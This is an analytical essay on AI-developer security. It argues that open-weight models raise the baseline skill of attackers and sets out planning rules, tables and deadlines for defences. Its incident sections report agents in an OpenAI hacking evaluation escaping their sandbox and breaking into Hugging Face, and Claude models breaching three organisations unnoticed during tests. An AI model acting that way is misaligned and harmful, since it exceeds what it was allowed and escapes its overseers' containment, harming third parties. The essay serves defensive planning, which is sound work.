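A team gains skill from the model only if the model is better than the team, and the gain is the difference in skill, O − S. A team that is better than the model may still save time by using it. On this reasoning, the gain in skill shrinks from RAND's lowest tier to its highest.

Amateurs (OC1) have the most to gain from a model's help, but many can't tell when the model has gone wrong. Still, the hacker in the OALABS case had little skill and broke into 14 companies using closed models from late 2025. Open-weight models have since scored higher than those models on several tests. Amateurs will probably threaten badly maintained systems long before they threaten a model's weights.

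Lone professionals (OC2) may gain the most. They know enough to choose a target, set up the tools and correct the model, but they are rarely expert in every stage of an intrusion. A lone hacker used closed models to break into nine Mexican government agencies, which shows how much one person can do with a model's help. A criminal syndicate (OC3) already has experienced people, but a model can fill in for a specialist the syndicate lacks and let it work on more victims at once.

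A state operation at OC4, with a hundred people, already has its own specialists, so a model mainly helps it run more operations. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 evidently found a commercial model useful. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that the group's operators sometimes typed little more than "Yes, continue", while requests came at a rate that Anthropic called "physically impossible" for a human-led team. If a model did half the work of each operation, the same staff could run about twice as many.

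RAND defines OC5 operations as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, so a model that anyone can download should add little to it. They also use methods that no model supplies, such as placing an employee inside the company or intercepting equipment being shipped to it. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A better hacking model would do little to help someone plant such a device.

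One test suggests that even the most skilled attackers gain something from AI models. An official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tried a Mythos model on highly secure government systems and that it found flaws within hours, though it had not necessarily exploited them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems." If the official is right, a model of this class can save experts time even on hardened targets. Mythos is closed, but the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

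The argument so far has been that the model replaces missing skill. If it mainly multiplies the skill people already have, as Uren thinks, large expert teams gain most. A model that let everyone do three times as much would give a team of a hundred the equivalent of 200 extra people, but a lone professional the equivalent of only two. The model probably does both. But an OC5 operation with a thousand people and several years to spend on one target is rarely short of labour, so extra labour should improve its chance of success less than a small group's.

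A model also changes only some of the attributes that define an attacker's tier. RAND treats its tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so an operation can move part of the way from one tier to the next. A lone professional with Kimi K3.1 Pro may have the expertise and working hours of a small syndicate, but not its servers, insiders or money.

### More attempts at the same level

An example with invented numbers shows why a rise in the lower tiers matters to a company that already defends against syndicates. Suppose the company faces the following operations in a year, and a model lifts some of the weaker ones to the level of a syndicate:

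| Tier | Operations a year | Share at syndicate level with a model | Syndicate-level attempts without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 200 | 2% | 0 | 4 |
| OC2 | 50 | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| OC3 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 255 | | 5 | 19 |

If each syndicate-level attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, the increase in attempts alone raises the chance of at least one success in the year from 14 percent to 44 percent. To get back to 14 percent, the company would have to cut the chance of success per attempt to about 0.8 percent.

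The same year might also bring one state operation, and a model would raise that number slightly or not at all. A developer that had planned only for the strongest attacker it could imagine would barely change its threat model, even though its risk from all other attackers had tripled.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

AI companies were targets long before 2026. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone had irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but the best-documented break-in at an AI company had no human attacker.

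In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. To find out the most that both models could do, it turned off the filters that block hacking in its products. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model in OpenAI's evaluations has solved, and many of the agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere.

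OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages. Some reach the internet through it. |
| June 26 to July 5 | Agents take control of the server. An alert on June 27 leads staff to the test, but they let it continue. The server fails on July 4, and OpenAI takes it offline the next day. |
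| July 7 to 9 | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents find another way onto the internet. |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents find exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts and use them, along with flaws in the company's systems, to get in. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. |
| July 19 to 21 | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and announces it publicly. |

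The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took login details for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform, and read some private data. They went from one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

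Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. A person taking one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days to try as many. That would use up the several weeks that RAND allows a lone professional, although a good one would waste fewer attempts. Hugging Face concluded that AI agents greatly increase how many paths an attacker can test and how quickly the attacker can replace one that fails. According to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, the agent ran every destructive command it sent to the cloud provider only as a simulation, a precaution that a criminal might not take.

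Afonin (2026) recounts in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the intrusion or who was operating it. When frontier models refused to help with parts of the response, its staff turned to GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models. Noqta, a technology site, argues that the company chose GLM-5.2 because nothing else could do the job during a live incident, not because it was cheap. Because staff ran the model privately, they also did not have to send evidence full of stolen credentials to another company. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, though access would have been more useful before the attack.

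It is harder to tell whether an open-weight model could also have carried out the attack. The unreleased research model carried out most of it, including the main chain of steps into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol did much less. Its agents used login details already public, repeated an exploit other agents had worked out, and read small amounts of protected data. When one tried to get wider access from the machine it had entered, Hugging Face's systems blocked the attempt.

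GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model available in July. It had failed at every long attack that Irregular gave it, so it could hardly have carried out the whole intrusion by itself, but it might have managed some of the parts that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out. Saebo and colleagues found that two newer open-weight models usually succeeded when they started from a nearly complete exploit. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much stronger than GLM-5.2, but nobody has published a comparison between it and OpenAI's research model, and no open-weight model has been shown to do everything the research model did.

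Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees the breach as a failure of containment more than a story about attackers, and thinks that long-standing security basics still decide the outcome. The containment view fits OpenAI, where the agents began on the company's own network with a login it had given them, better than it fits Hugging Face, which they reached over the internet as any outside attacker would. Security basics still mattered at Hugging Face, because the attack there began with exposed credentials.

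### Cathedral's agents enter Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier, and it was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents got in through ordinary software from other companies, which Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT.

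The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, details of job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The systems also held basic records of user accounts and contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic says the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products, so the 12 hours leave out part of the effort. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's. According to Anthropic, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a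 fix, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about what the test means. Cathedral's draft report described a serious mismatch between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in how the test is seen, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

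Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although every company finds this difficult. An unnamed US official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. China's best state hackers were probably already ahead of a new startup, so Cathedral's result is more worrying as a sign of what less skilled groups can do.

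None of these three accounts names the models behind Cathedral's agents, so the incident isn't direct evidence of what an open-weight model can do. An open-weight model might well have managed it. A researcher with a good harness had already used GLM-5.1, alongside closed models, to find unknown flaws in widely used software, and GLM-5.3 was available by the time of Cathedral's test. But Cathedral had professional staff and $160 million from investors, so an amateur with the same model would probably have done worse.

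The model is known in an earlier case, which was also part of a bug-hunting programme. On July 25, 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that they used Opus 5, a closed Anthropic model, and reached internal systems in under 72 hours. The team had three people, according to the title of CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. That is much closer to RAND's lone professional than to a syndicate of ten, and they took days, while RAND allows weeks. Nobody seems to have repeated the attempt with an open-weight model.

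Cathedral's and Hacktron's results concern the outer parts of an AI company, and neither is known to have come close to accessing any model weights. Those outer parts still hold valuable information. Staff discuss unreleased models on Slack, for example, and stolen salary records and account details would help an attacker trick or bribe employees.

### Defences that count on attackers being scarce

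Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most security programmes assume what it calls attacker scarcity, meaning that serious attacks need a lot of time from rare experts, so only a few targets face them at once. A software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert intruders only because those intruders have more valuable targets. Irregular warns that models are making the hardest steps easy enough to repeat against many targets. A model can have this effect without running a whole attack, as long as it speeds up the steps that used to require a specialist.

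Irregular was writing about frontier models, but open-weight models extend its argument to attackers whom no developer can ban. The argument applies more to an AI developer's suppliers than to the developer itself. The developer's model weights have long been an obvious target for expert attackers, so it should never have counted on being overlooked, but its suppliers may have. A small company that makes sales software may never have faced a determined expert, yet a flaw in its product can let an attacker into Anthropic. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, Anthropic advises other companies to expect the same of their suppliers as of themselves.

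Controls differ in how much they depend on an attacker's lack of time or skill. The first four in this table depend on it heavily and the last four do so much less:

| Control | Why it works | What an open-weight model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurity, such as undocumented internal systems | Attackers give up before they understand the system | The model can keep reading code and documents cheaply |
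| Slow patching | Writing an exploit takes attackers longer than installing the fix takes the company | Attackers may have an exploit within hours |
| Weekly or quarterly reviews | Attacks last longer than the time between reviews | An attack can begin and end between two reviews |
| Staff who check every alert | There are few enough alerts to check | Many more attempts, and more false alarms to sort from real ones |
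| Isolation | The protected machine has no connection to the attacker | Little, if the isolation is complete |
| Limits on outgoing data | A large file takes too long to copy | Little for weights, but small secrets still get out |
| Hardware keys | A stolen password isn't enough to log in | Little at login, but the attacker may take over a session afterwards |
| Approval by two people | An attacker has to deceive or corrupt both | More convincing messages at lower cost |

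Secrecy about systems was never very reliable, and AI companies also give secrets away by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview early because it had misconfigured its website software, and that later that month it exposed the source code of Claude Code.

Slow patching is the weakest of these controls. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working Firefox attack within 12 hours from fixes that had not yet reached users. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers targeted 88 percent of known flaws within two days. The figure presumably covers only flaws that were attacked at all, but for those a monthly update would usually come too late. OpenAI had this problem too. On July 19, agents in its test environment found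 that the machine they were running on had a recently published flaw, adapted a public exploit and took control of the machine. An open-weight model could quite possibly have done that step, since most of the work was already public.

Reviews fail in a similar way. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours and OpenAI's needed less than 13 to spread through Hugging Face, so even a daily review might have come too late. Anthropic advises that a security team built around a spreadsheet and a weekly meeting is unlikely to keep up. Its own experience supports this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The first break-in happened in April, about three months before the search. According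 to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the organisations had not noticed either.

More frequent alerts don't help if people misjudge them. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In Irregular's view, a very large number of attack attempts will make such mistakes more common, because someone has to judge every alert and attackers can keep trying after each failure.

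### Defences that hold against a better model

Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example of a control that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Copying the three terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would take just under seven hours at one gigabit per second, 28 days at ten megabits per second, and 278 days at one megabit per second. At that last speed, a thief who went unnoticed for a month would have about a ninth of the file. A more capable model can't make the connection faster, although the thief could halve the time by compressing the weights.

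The same limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A one-megabyte document describing a training method would pass through the slowest of those connections in eight seconds, so the developer has to control who can read it.

Limits are also harder to apply to a model that is sold to customers. RAND notes that such models usually have to stay online at all times, which restricts how far a company can isolate them. An unreleased model with a few internal users needs much less traffic, so the developer can guard it more strictly.

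Two-person approval is stronger than one-person approval because an attacker has to deceive both people. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each person, and the attempts are independent, the chance of deceiving both is 1 percent. If better AI-written messages raised the chance per person to 20 percent, the chance of deceiving both would rise to 4 percent. The control would still help, but less than before. It would help even less if both people relied on the same false message, or if the software that asks for their approval had a flaw.

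Software flaws are the main reason to be careful about calling a machine "isolated". OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep agents off the internet, but it contained a software package server that could reach outside, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that server. When software blocks a machine's connections, the isolation depends on that software having no flaws, and models are becoming good at finding them. A machine with no cable to the outside avoids this problem because it doesn't need software to block its connections.

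OpenAI concludes that companies should have several independent controls for each purpose, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, and should use their own AI agents to test constantly whether the controls still work. Irregular notes that separating privileges and restricting remote access have worked for decades, but companies apply them inconsistently and fail to maintain them as their systems change. A model that can try thousands of paths will find the resulting gaps, but AI can also help defenders find them first.

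### What developers say they are defending against

In the spring of 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees but not states. Judged by skill alone, SL3 is still the right level for syndicates under the assumed minimum. But more operations will be as strong as those SL3 was built to stop, and the best-equipped syndicates will be somewhat stronger.

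Some companies have gone further in some areas. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave, but it enforces the limit through its network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. That difference matters more when attackers have good models, because a limit enforced in hardware gives them less software to attack. Anthropic's published roadmap shows a gap between its current security and the security it wants within about a year.

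The essay says companies should protect their riskier unreleased models against at least OC4 attackers. It describes OpenAI's framework as unusual because it provides for extra protection that a model may need during development, even if the company never releases it. But OpenAI promises this protection only for models that have reached, or that it expects to reach, Critical, its highest category of danger. An unreleased model can be more dangerous than any model on sale without reaching that category.

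OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for hacking ability in their frameworks. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, covers models that can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex this rating as a precaution. According to Irregular, Anthropic's criteria are similar, and Google DeepMind treats hacking as one of four main areas of risk.

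These thresholds measure how dangerous the developer's own model would be if stolen. They don't specify how much AI help to assume the thief has. If a developer trained nothing new for a year, none of its models would cross a threshold, but the best open-weight model would probably improve, making the developer's weights easier to steal. A security plan tied only to the developer's own models would not account for this added risk.

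RAND's tiers don't specify how much AI help an attacker has, because they measure attackers in people, time and money. The draft SL5 standard of 2026 defines the OC5 operations it plans for in similar terms and doesn't specify a level of AI help either. It hardly needs to, because a defence that could withstand an OC5 attacker should also withstand a criminal with a downloaded model. Assuming that every attacker has an open-weight model therefore changes little in the case for SL5, which rests on what states can already do.

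The assumption matters more to a company that has not reached SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at AI companies falls short of that level. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies and national security officials. The draft standard also says that private companies may need government help to meet some requirements. Until a developer reaches SL5, it has to know which weaker attackers can get through its existing defences, and open-weight models help those attackers most.

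OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach comes closer to stating an assumption about attackers' use of AI. It advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction, and to plan for attackers who find flaws faster and try many routes at once. OpenAI is also redesigning its own research systems because it expects that an attacker, or one of its own models, may take over any single machine through an unknown flaw. But the report says the wider threat will come when "comparable capabilities become available" to outsiders, and it doesn't give a date or name a model.

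A developer could make the assumption precise enough to test by writing, for example, that every capable attacker has a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro without refusals, a harness as good as the developer's own, and as many tokens as the budget of the attacker's tier allows. Its security staff could then run that model against the company's systems and, with permission, those of its suppliers. Attackers the developer can't see could already break into anything the model broke into. Tests with a frontier model would warn the staff of attacks that may become common later.

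## Dating security work against a rising minimum

A developer that starts a security project today will rely on the result months or years from now, when attackers have better models. The formula for the assumed minimum, A(t) ≥ F(t − L), becomes a planning rule when t is a future date. At month T, counting from today, every capable attacker has help at least as good as F(T − L). A control that must still hold T months from now should therefore withstand at least the frontier of T − L months from now. (In the discussion of exploits, T stood for the ability an attack requires. Here it is a number of months.)

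T is the number of months from when engineers start building a security control to the last day the developer relies on it. If they need a year to build it and won't upgrade it for six months after that, T is 18.

### An 18-month project

Barry put the lag of GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, so take L = 6.5. With T = 18, the control should withstand the frontier of 11.5 months from now. Nobody can test against a model that doesn't exist yet, but past growth gives a rough idea of its ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, then

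F(T − L) / F(0) = 2^((T − L)/D)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the result is 2^(11.5/4.7), or about 5.5. In 18 months, every capable attacker would have a model that could handle tasks 5.5 times as long as today's best closed model can. Other lags and doubling times give different answers:

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6.5 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 7.9 times | 5.5 times | 3.3 times |
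| 5.7 months | 5.5 times | 4.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 8 months | 3.4 times | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |

The four-month lag is the low end of AISI's July 2026 estimate, and the ten-month lag is the high end of its estimate for 2025. Across the top row, the range of lags changes the answer by a factor of 2.4. Down the middle column, the range of doubling times changes it by a factor of two, so at 18 months the two uncertainties matter about equally.

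For slower projects, the doubling time matters more. At T = 36, the lag still changes the answer by a factor of 2.4, but the doubling time changes it by a factor of six, from about 13 times today's frontier to about 78. Finishing a project six months late raises the minimum it faces by as much as a six-month reduction in the lag would. A developer can reduce its own delays, so it would often gain more from finishing sooner than from a better estimate of L.

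All these figures extrapolate a trend whose rate has changed before. AISI warns that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law." The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. A 9.8-month doubling time would cut the factor of 5.5 to 2.3. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose above AISI's trend, so today's frontier is also an uncertain starting point.

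A time horizon 5.5 times as long doesn't make attackers 5.5 times as dangerous, because the effect depends on how long the steps of an attack take. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A model with 5.5 times that horizon could do tasks of about 88 minutes at the same success rate. If the hardest step in a theft takes an expert an hour, the second model could do it reliably and the first couldn't. The longer horizon matters much less if every step takes ten minutes, or if one takes a week.

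For slow projects, the factor is more useful for choosing the type of control than for setting its exact strength. A developer can't yet test a building planned for 2029 against the models of 2029, so it has reason to prefer controls that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as leaving out a network connection or limiting its bandwidth.

AISI itself had a project overtaken in this way. It spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in five. AISI built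 the range to test frontier models. A company planning for open-weight models has a few months more, because those models lag the frontier.

### Testing with models the attackers don't have yet

If the time a control has to last (T) is shorter than the lag between closed and open-weight models (L), closed models have already reached the minimum capability it should withstand. For example, with a lag of five months, a control that has to last three months should withstand an attacker using the best closed models of two months ago. An AI developer with a model at that level can run it without customer safeguards to find weaknesses in its own systems, and fix them before open-weight models catch up.

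GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Until then, OpenAI can use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack its own systems and fix the weaknesses it finds. In half its runs on Zero Energy, the model needed no more than 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, so a hundred similar attacks might cost around $17,000, plus the much larger cost of staff to check and fix the findings. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

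The developer can set a deadline for each weakness according to the least capable model that finds it:

| Least capable model that gets in | When every capable attacker could have similar help |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | Now |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, closed | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
| An unreleased model due out in two months | Six to nine months from now |

The first test should use the open-weight model, because any flaw it finds is already overdue for fixing. These may be ordinary flaws, which a developer doesn't need its best model to look for. The Deep View reports that when Claude models broke into three real companies during Anthropic's tests, they used weak passwords and services that required no login, and found no complex flaws.

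A developer whose staff can use a model U months before release has L + U months before open-weight models match it. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, so U was at least several days for that model, and OpenAI's staff presumably had it for longer. A developer would also need to repeat the tests as the model improved. For example, AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

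A developer can lose this head start in three ways. Someone who steals the unreleased model has no lag. If an attacker gets past the access controls on a released model, the developer has only the U months before release. A rival can also release an equally good model first, and attackers may misuse that one instead. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, so a company shouldn't count on being far ahead of its competitors.

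A failed test attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, because a real attacker may give the model more tokens or a better harness. The tests can also do harm. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Staff who run such tests need to watch the agents closely, be able to stop them, and strictly limit what they can reach outside the company.

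Suppliers are finding flaws in their own products over the same months, which gives their customers more updates to install. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, calls this a "forced correction" after years of neglected flaws, and wants organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). A fix makes a product safer only once customers install it, and until then attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

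### Lead times from hours to years

Some controls take hours to change and others take years, so a single security deadline makes little sense. The table uses a lag of 6.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months. The values of T are illustrative:

| Work | T | Minimum to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Installing patches, closing exposed services | Hours or days | The frontier of about six months ago |
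| Changing logins, permissions and network layout | 6 months | Roughly today's frontier |
| Buildings, processors and staff vetting | 24 to 36 months | About 13 to 78 times today's frontier |

#### Hours and days

CrowdStrike (2026) measured how quickly attackers exploit flaws after someone publishes a proof of concept. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed happened within 48 hours of publication. The figure covers only exploitation that CrowdStrike saw, so it is not a share of all known flaws, as The Deep View reported.

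Even with that narrower meaning, the figure implies that if a company patches two days after a proof of concept appears, most of the attacks have already happened. The company has to install the fix when the supplier releases it, which may be before the proof of concept appears, or block access to the vulnerable service until it does. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike calls the usual 30-day patch window "completely obsolete", and SecurityBrief reports that attackers exploited one flaw, React2Shell, within five hours of its disclosure.

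CrowdStrike says that fast exploitation predates frontier AI models but expects them to make it faster. The case for quick patching is therefore strong even without assuming that attackers have open-weight models. These models add to the threat by helping attackers exploit flaws for which nobody has published a proof of concept. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks started from fixes that had not yet reached users, so no customer could have prevented them by patching promptly. Exposing fewer systems does help in such cases. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advised in December both putting less on the internet and patching within hours.

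#### Months

It takes time to replace passwords with hardware keys, remove old permissions or divide a network into separate parts, because staff have to find every program that relies on the old arrangement, and some of those programs belong to suppliers. SNARKY SPIDER, a criminal group that CrowdStrike tracks, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. At that speed, a security team that reads alerts will usually be too late, so permissions have to limit what one stolen account can reach.

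Self-testing is most useful for this kind of work. The changes take about as long as the lag, so there is already a model as good as the one attackers will have when the work is finished. A developer can test the planned layout against that model before moving everyone over.

#### Years

The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, focuses on measures that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice," so companies have to plan them years ahead. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

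Processors are the clearest case of security work that has to start early. The draft calls for AI processors that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they send one another and refuse to run unauthorised code. Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, so a developer has to ask for them while the designers are still deciding on the architecture. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, memory isolation still depends on a protected part of the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks.

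Buildings need walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, paired doors that let people through one at a time, and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. The shielding is much easier to include during construction than to add later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy research group IAPS, makes the same point about data centres in general, and notes that some features are possible only if they are there from the start. US data centre companies raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, so they are making many of these choices now.

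Vetting staff also takes time. Under the draft, two people with the highest level of vetting must be present whenever anyone is in the most protected areas. The company has to monitor these people, screen them again every 13 months and interview their references. It needs enough people vetted to this level to cover every shift before it can open the building.

A company may also have to change how it trains its models. The draft limits how much data can leave the enclaves that hold the weights, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as companies do today. A developer that discovers this in 2028 would have to redesign its training methods as well as its network.

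No security standard for AI data centres existed when IAPS wrote. The SL5 draft appeared in March 2026 and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July, and neither is final. The NIST draft compares the threats with existing protections and gives basic recommendations. A company that waits for a final standard before talking to chip makers may miss a generation of processors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, partly because AI models will make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable.

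### Being early and being late

Some evidence supports the objection that much of this money will be wasted if attackers are slow to use open-weight models. Martin reported in November that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws, although Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

Whether to wait depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a developer pays c for every month that a control is ready before attackers become active, and loses b on average for every month that it is late. The cheapest finishing date is when the probability that attackers are already active reaches

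c / (c + b)

Suppose each month the control is in place before attackers are active costs $1 million in slower research and idle equipment. Once attackers are active, each month without the control brings a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion theft, an average loss of $10 million. The formula gives 1/11, so the developer should finish when the chance that attackers are active reaches about 9 percent. At that point, waiting another month has a 91 percent chance of saving $1 million and a 9 percent chance of losing an average of $10 million, so the expected saving equals the expected loss.

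The figures are invented, but they show that a developer can be right to finish early even if it thinks slow adoption is likely. For a small firm that would lose $100,000 a month by being late and pay the same $1 million for being early, the same calculation gives 91 percent, so the firm should wait.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. IAPS argues that private companies don't bear all the harm a breach does to national security and to their competitors, so they are likely to spend too little on preventing breaches. If the developer in the example bore only a fifth of the $1 billion, it would wait until the chance of active attackers reached 33 percent.

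Securing model weights too late is harmful because better security the month after a theft protects the next model but not the stolen one. The thief's hacking advantage should fade within several months as open-weight models catch up with the stolen frontier model. But the thief can do a great deal of damage in that time, and a rival company or state could use the model for research long after its hacking ability has become ordinary.

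The lack of a visible rise in attacks is also limited reassurance, because victims may not notice them. The three companies that Claude models broke into did not, and a careful thief would try to keep an AI developer from noticing too. A developer that waits for public evidence that attackers have adopted open-weight models may have time left only for patches and network changes.

The objection is right for controls that a developer can add quickly. There is little reason to hire extra staff to handle alerts a year before they arrive. The SL5 Task Force suggests splitting slow projects in a similar way. It wants companies to prepare the buildings, hardware and procedures early, so that they could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. They would pay for construction now and put off some of the running costs and the disruption to research.

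The protections take six months to put in place, about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which affects when the company should decide to add them. If it decides when a closed model first shows a dangerous new ability, and the lag is 6.5 months, the protections would be ready two weeks before an open-weight model has the same ability. With a lag of four months, they would be two months late. If the company waits for the open-weight model, they will be six months late whatever the lag.

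### Measurements that should change the plan

A developer should write down in advance which results would make it change L, D or its deadlines, because it will otherwise be tempted to explain away bad news. These thresholds are one possible set:

| Measurement | Latest reading | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in hacking, from AISI or Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months | Two results in a row outside this range |
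| Frontier's doubling time | 4.7 months in AISI's February 2026 estimate | A new estimate below 4 or above 8 months |
| Zero Energy | Solved by two closed models | First success by an open-weight model |
| Full control of the target on ExploitBench | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 tasks; leading American models: 20 on average | An open-weight model reaches 20 in an independent test |
| Attacks on the developer's own systems | Known only to the developer | The best open-weight model gets past a control that protects weights |
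| Time to install urgent fixes | Known only to the developer | Any exposed system unpatched after 24 hours |

Public tests can come too late to serve as the only warning. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. AISI published its comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 8, 34 days after the model became available to download. A developer should therefore run its own tests on the day new weights come out, and ignore the model maker's assurances until it has done so, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up even though Moonshot had cut back on hacking data.

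The plan should be easier to tighten than to relax, because one good result from an open-weight model is enough to raise the minimum permanently. A long gap between releases justifies raising L and perhaps postponing work against stronger attackers, but not removing a control that already has to stop Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI is adding active defences to its tests. The results will show how much a model's success depends on the absence of such defences, so they could justify larger changes to the plan in either direction.

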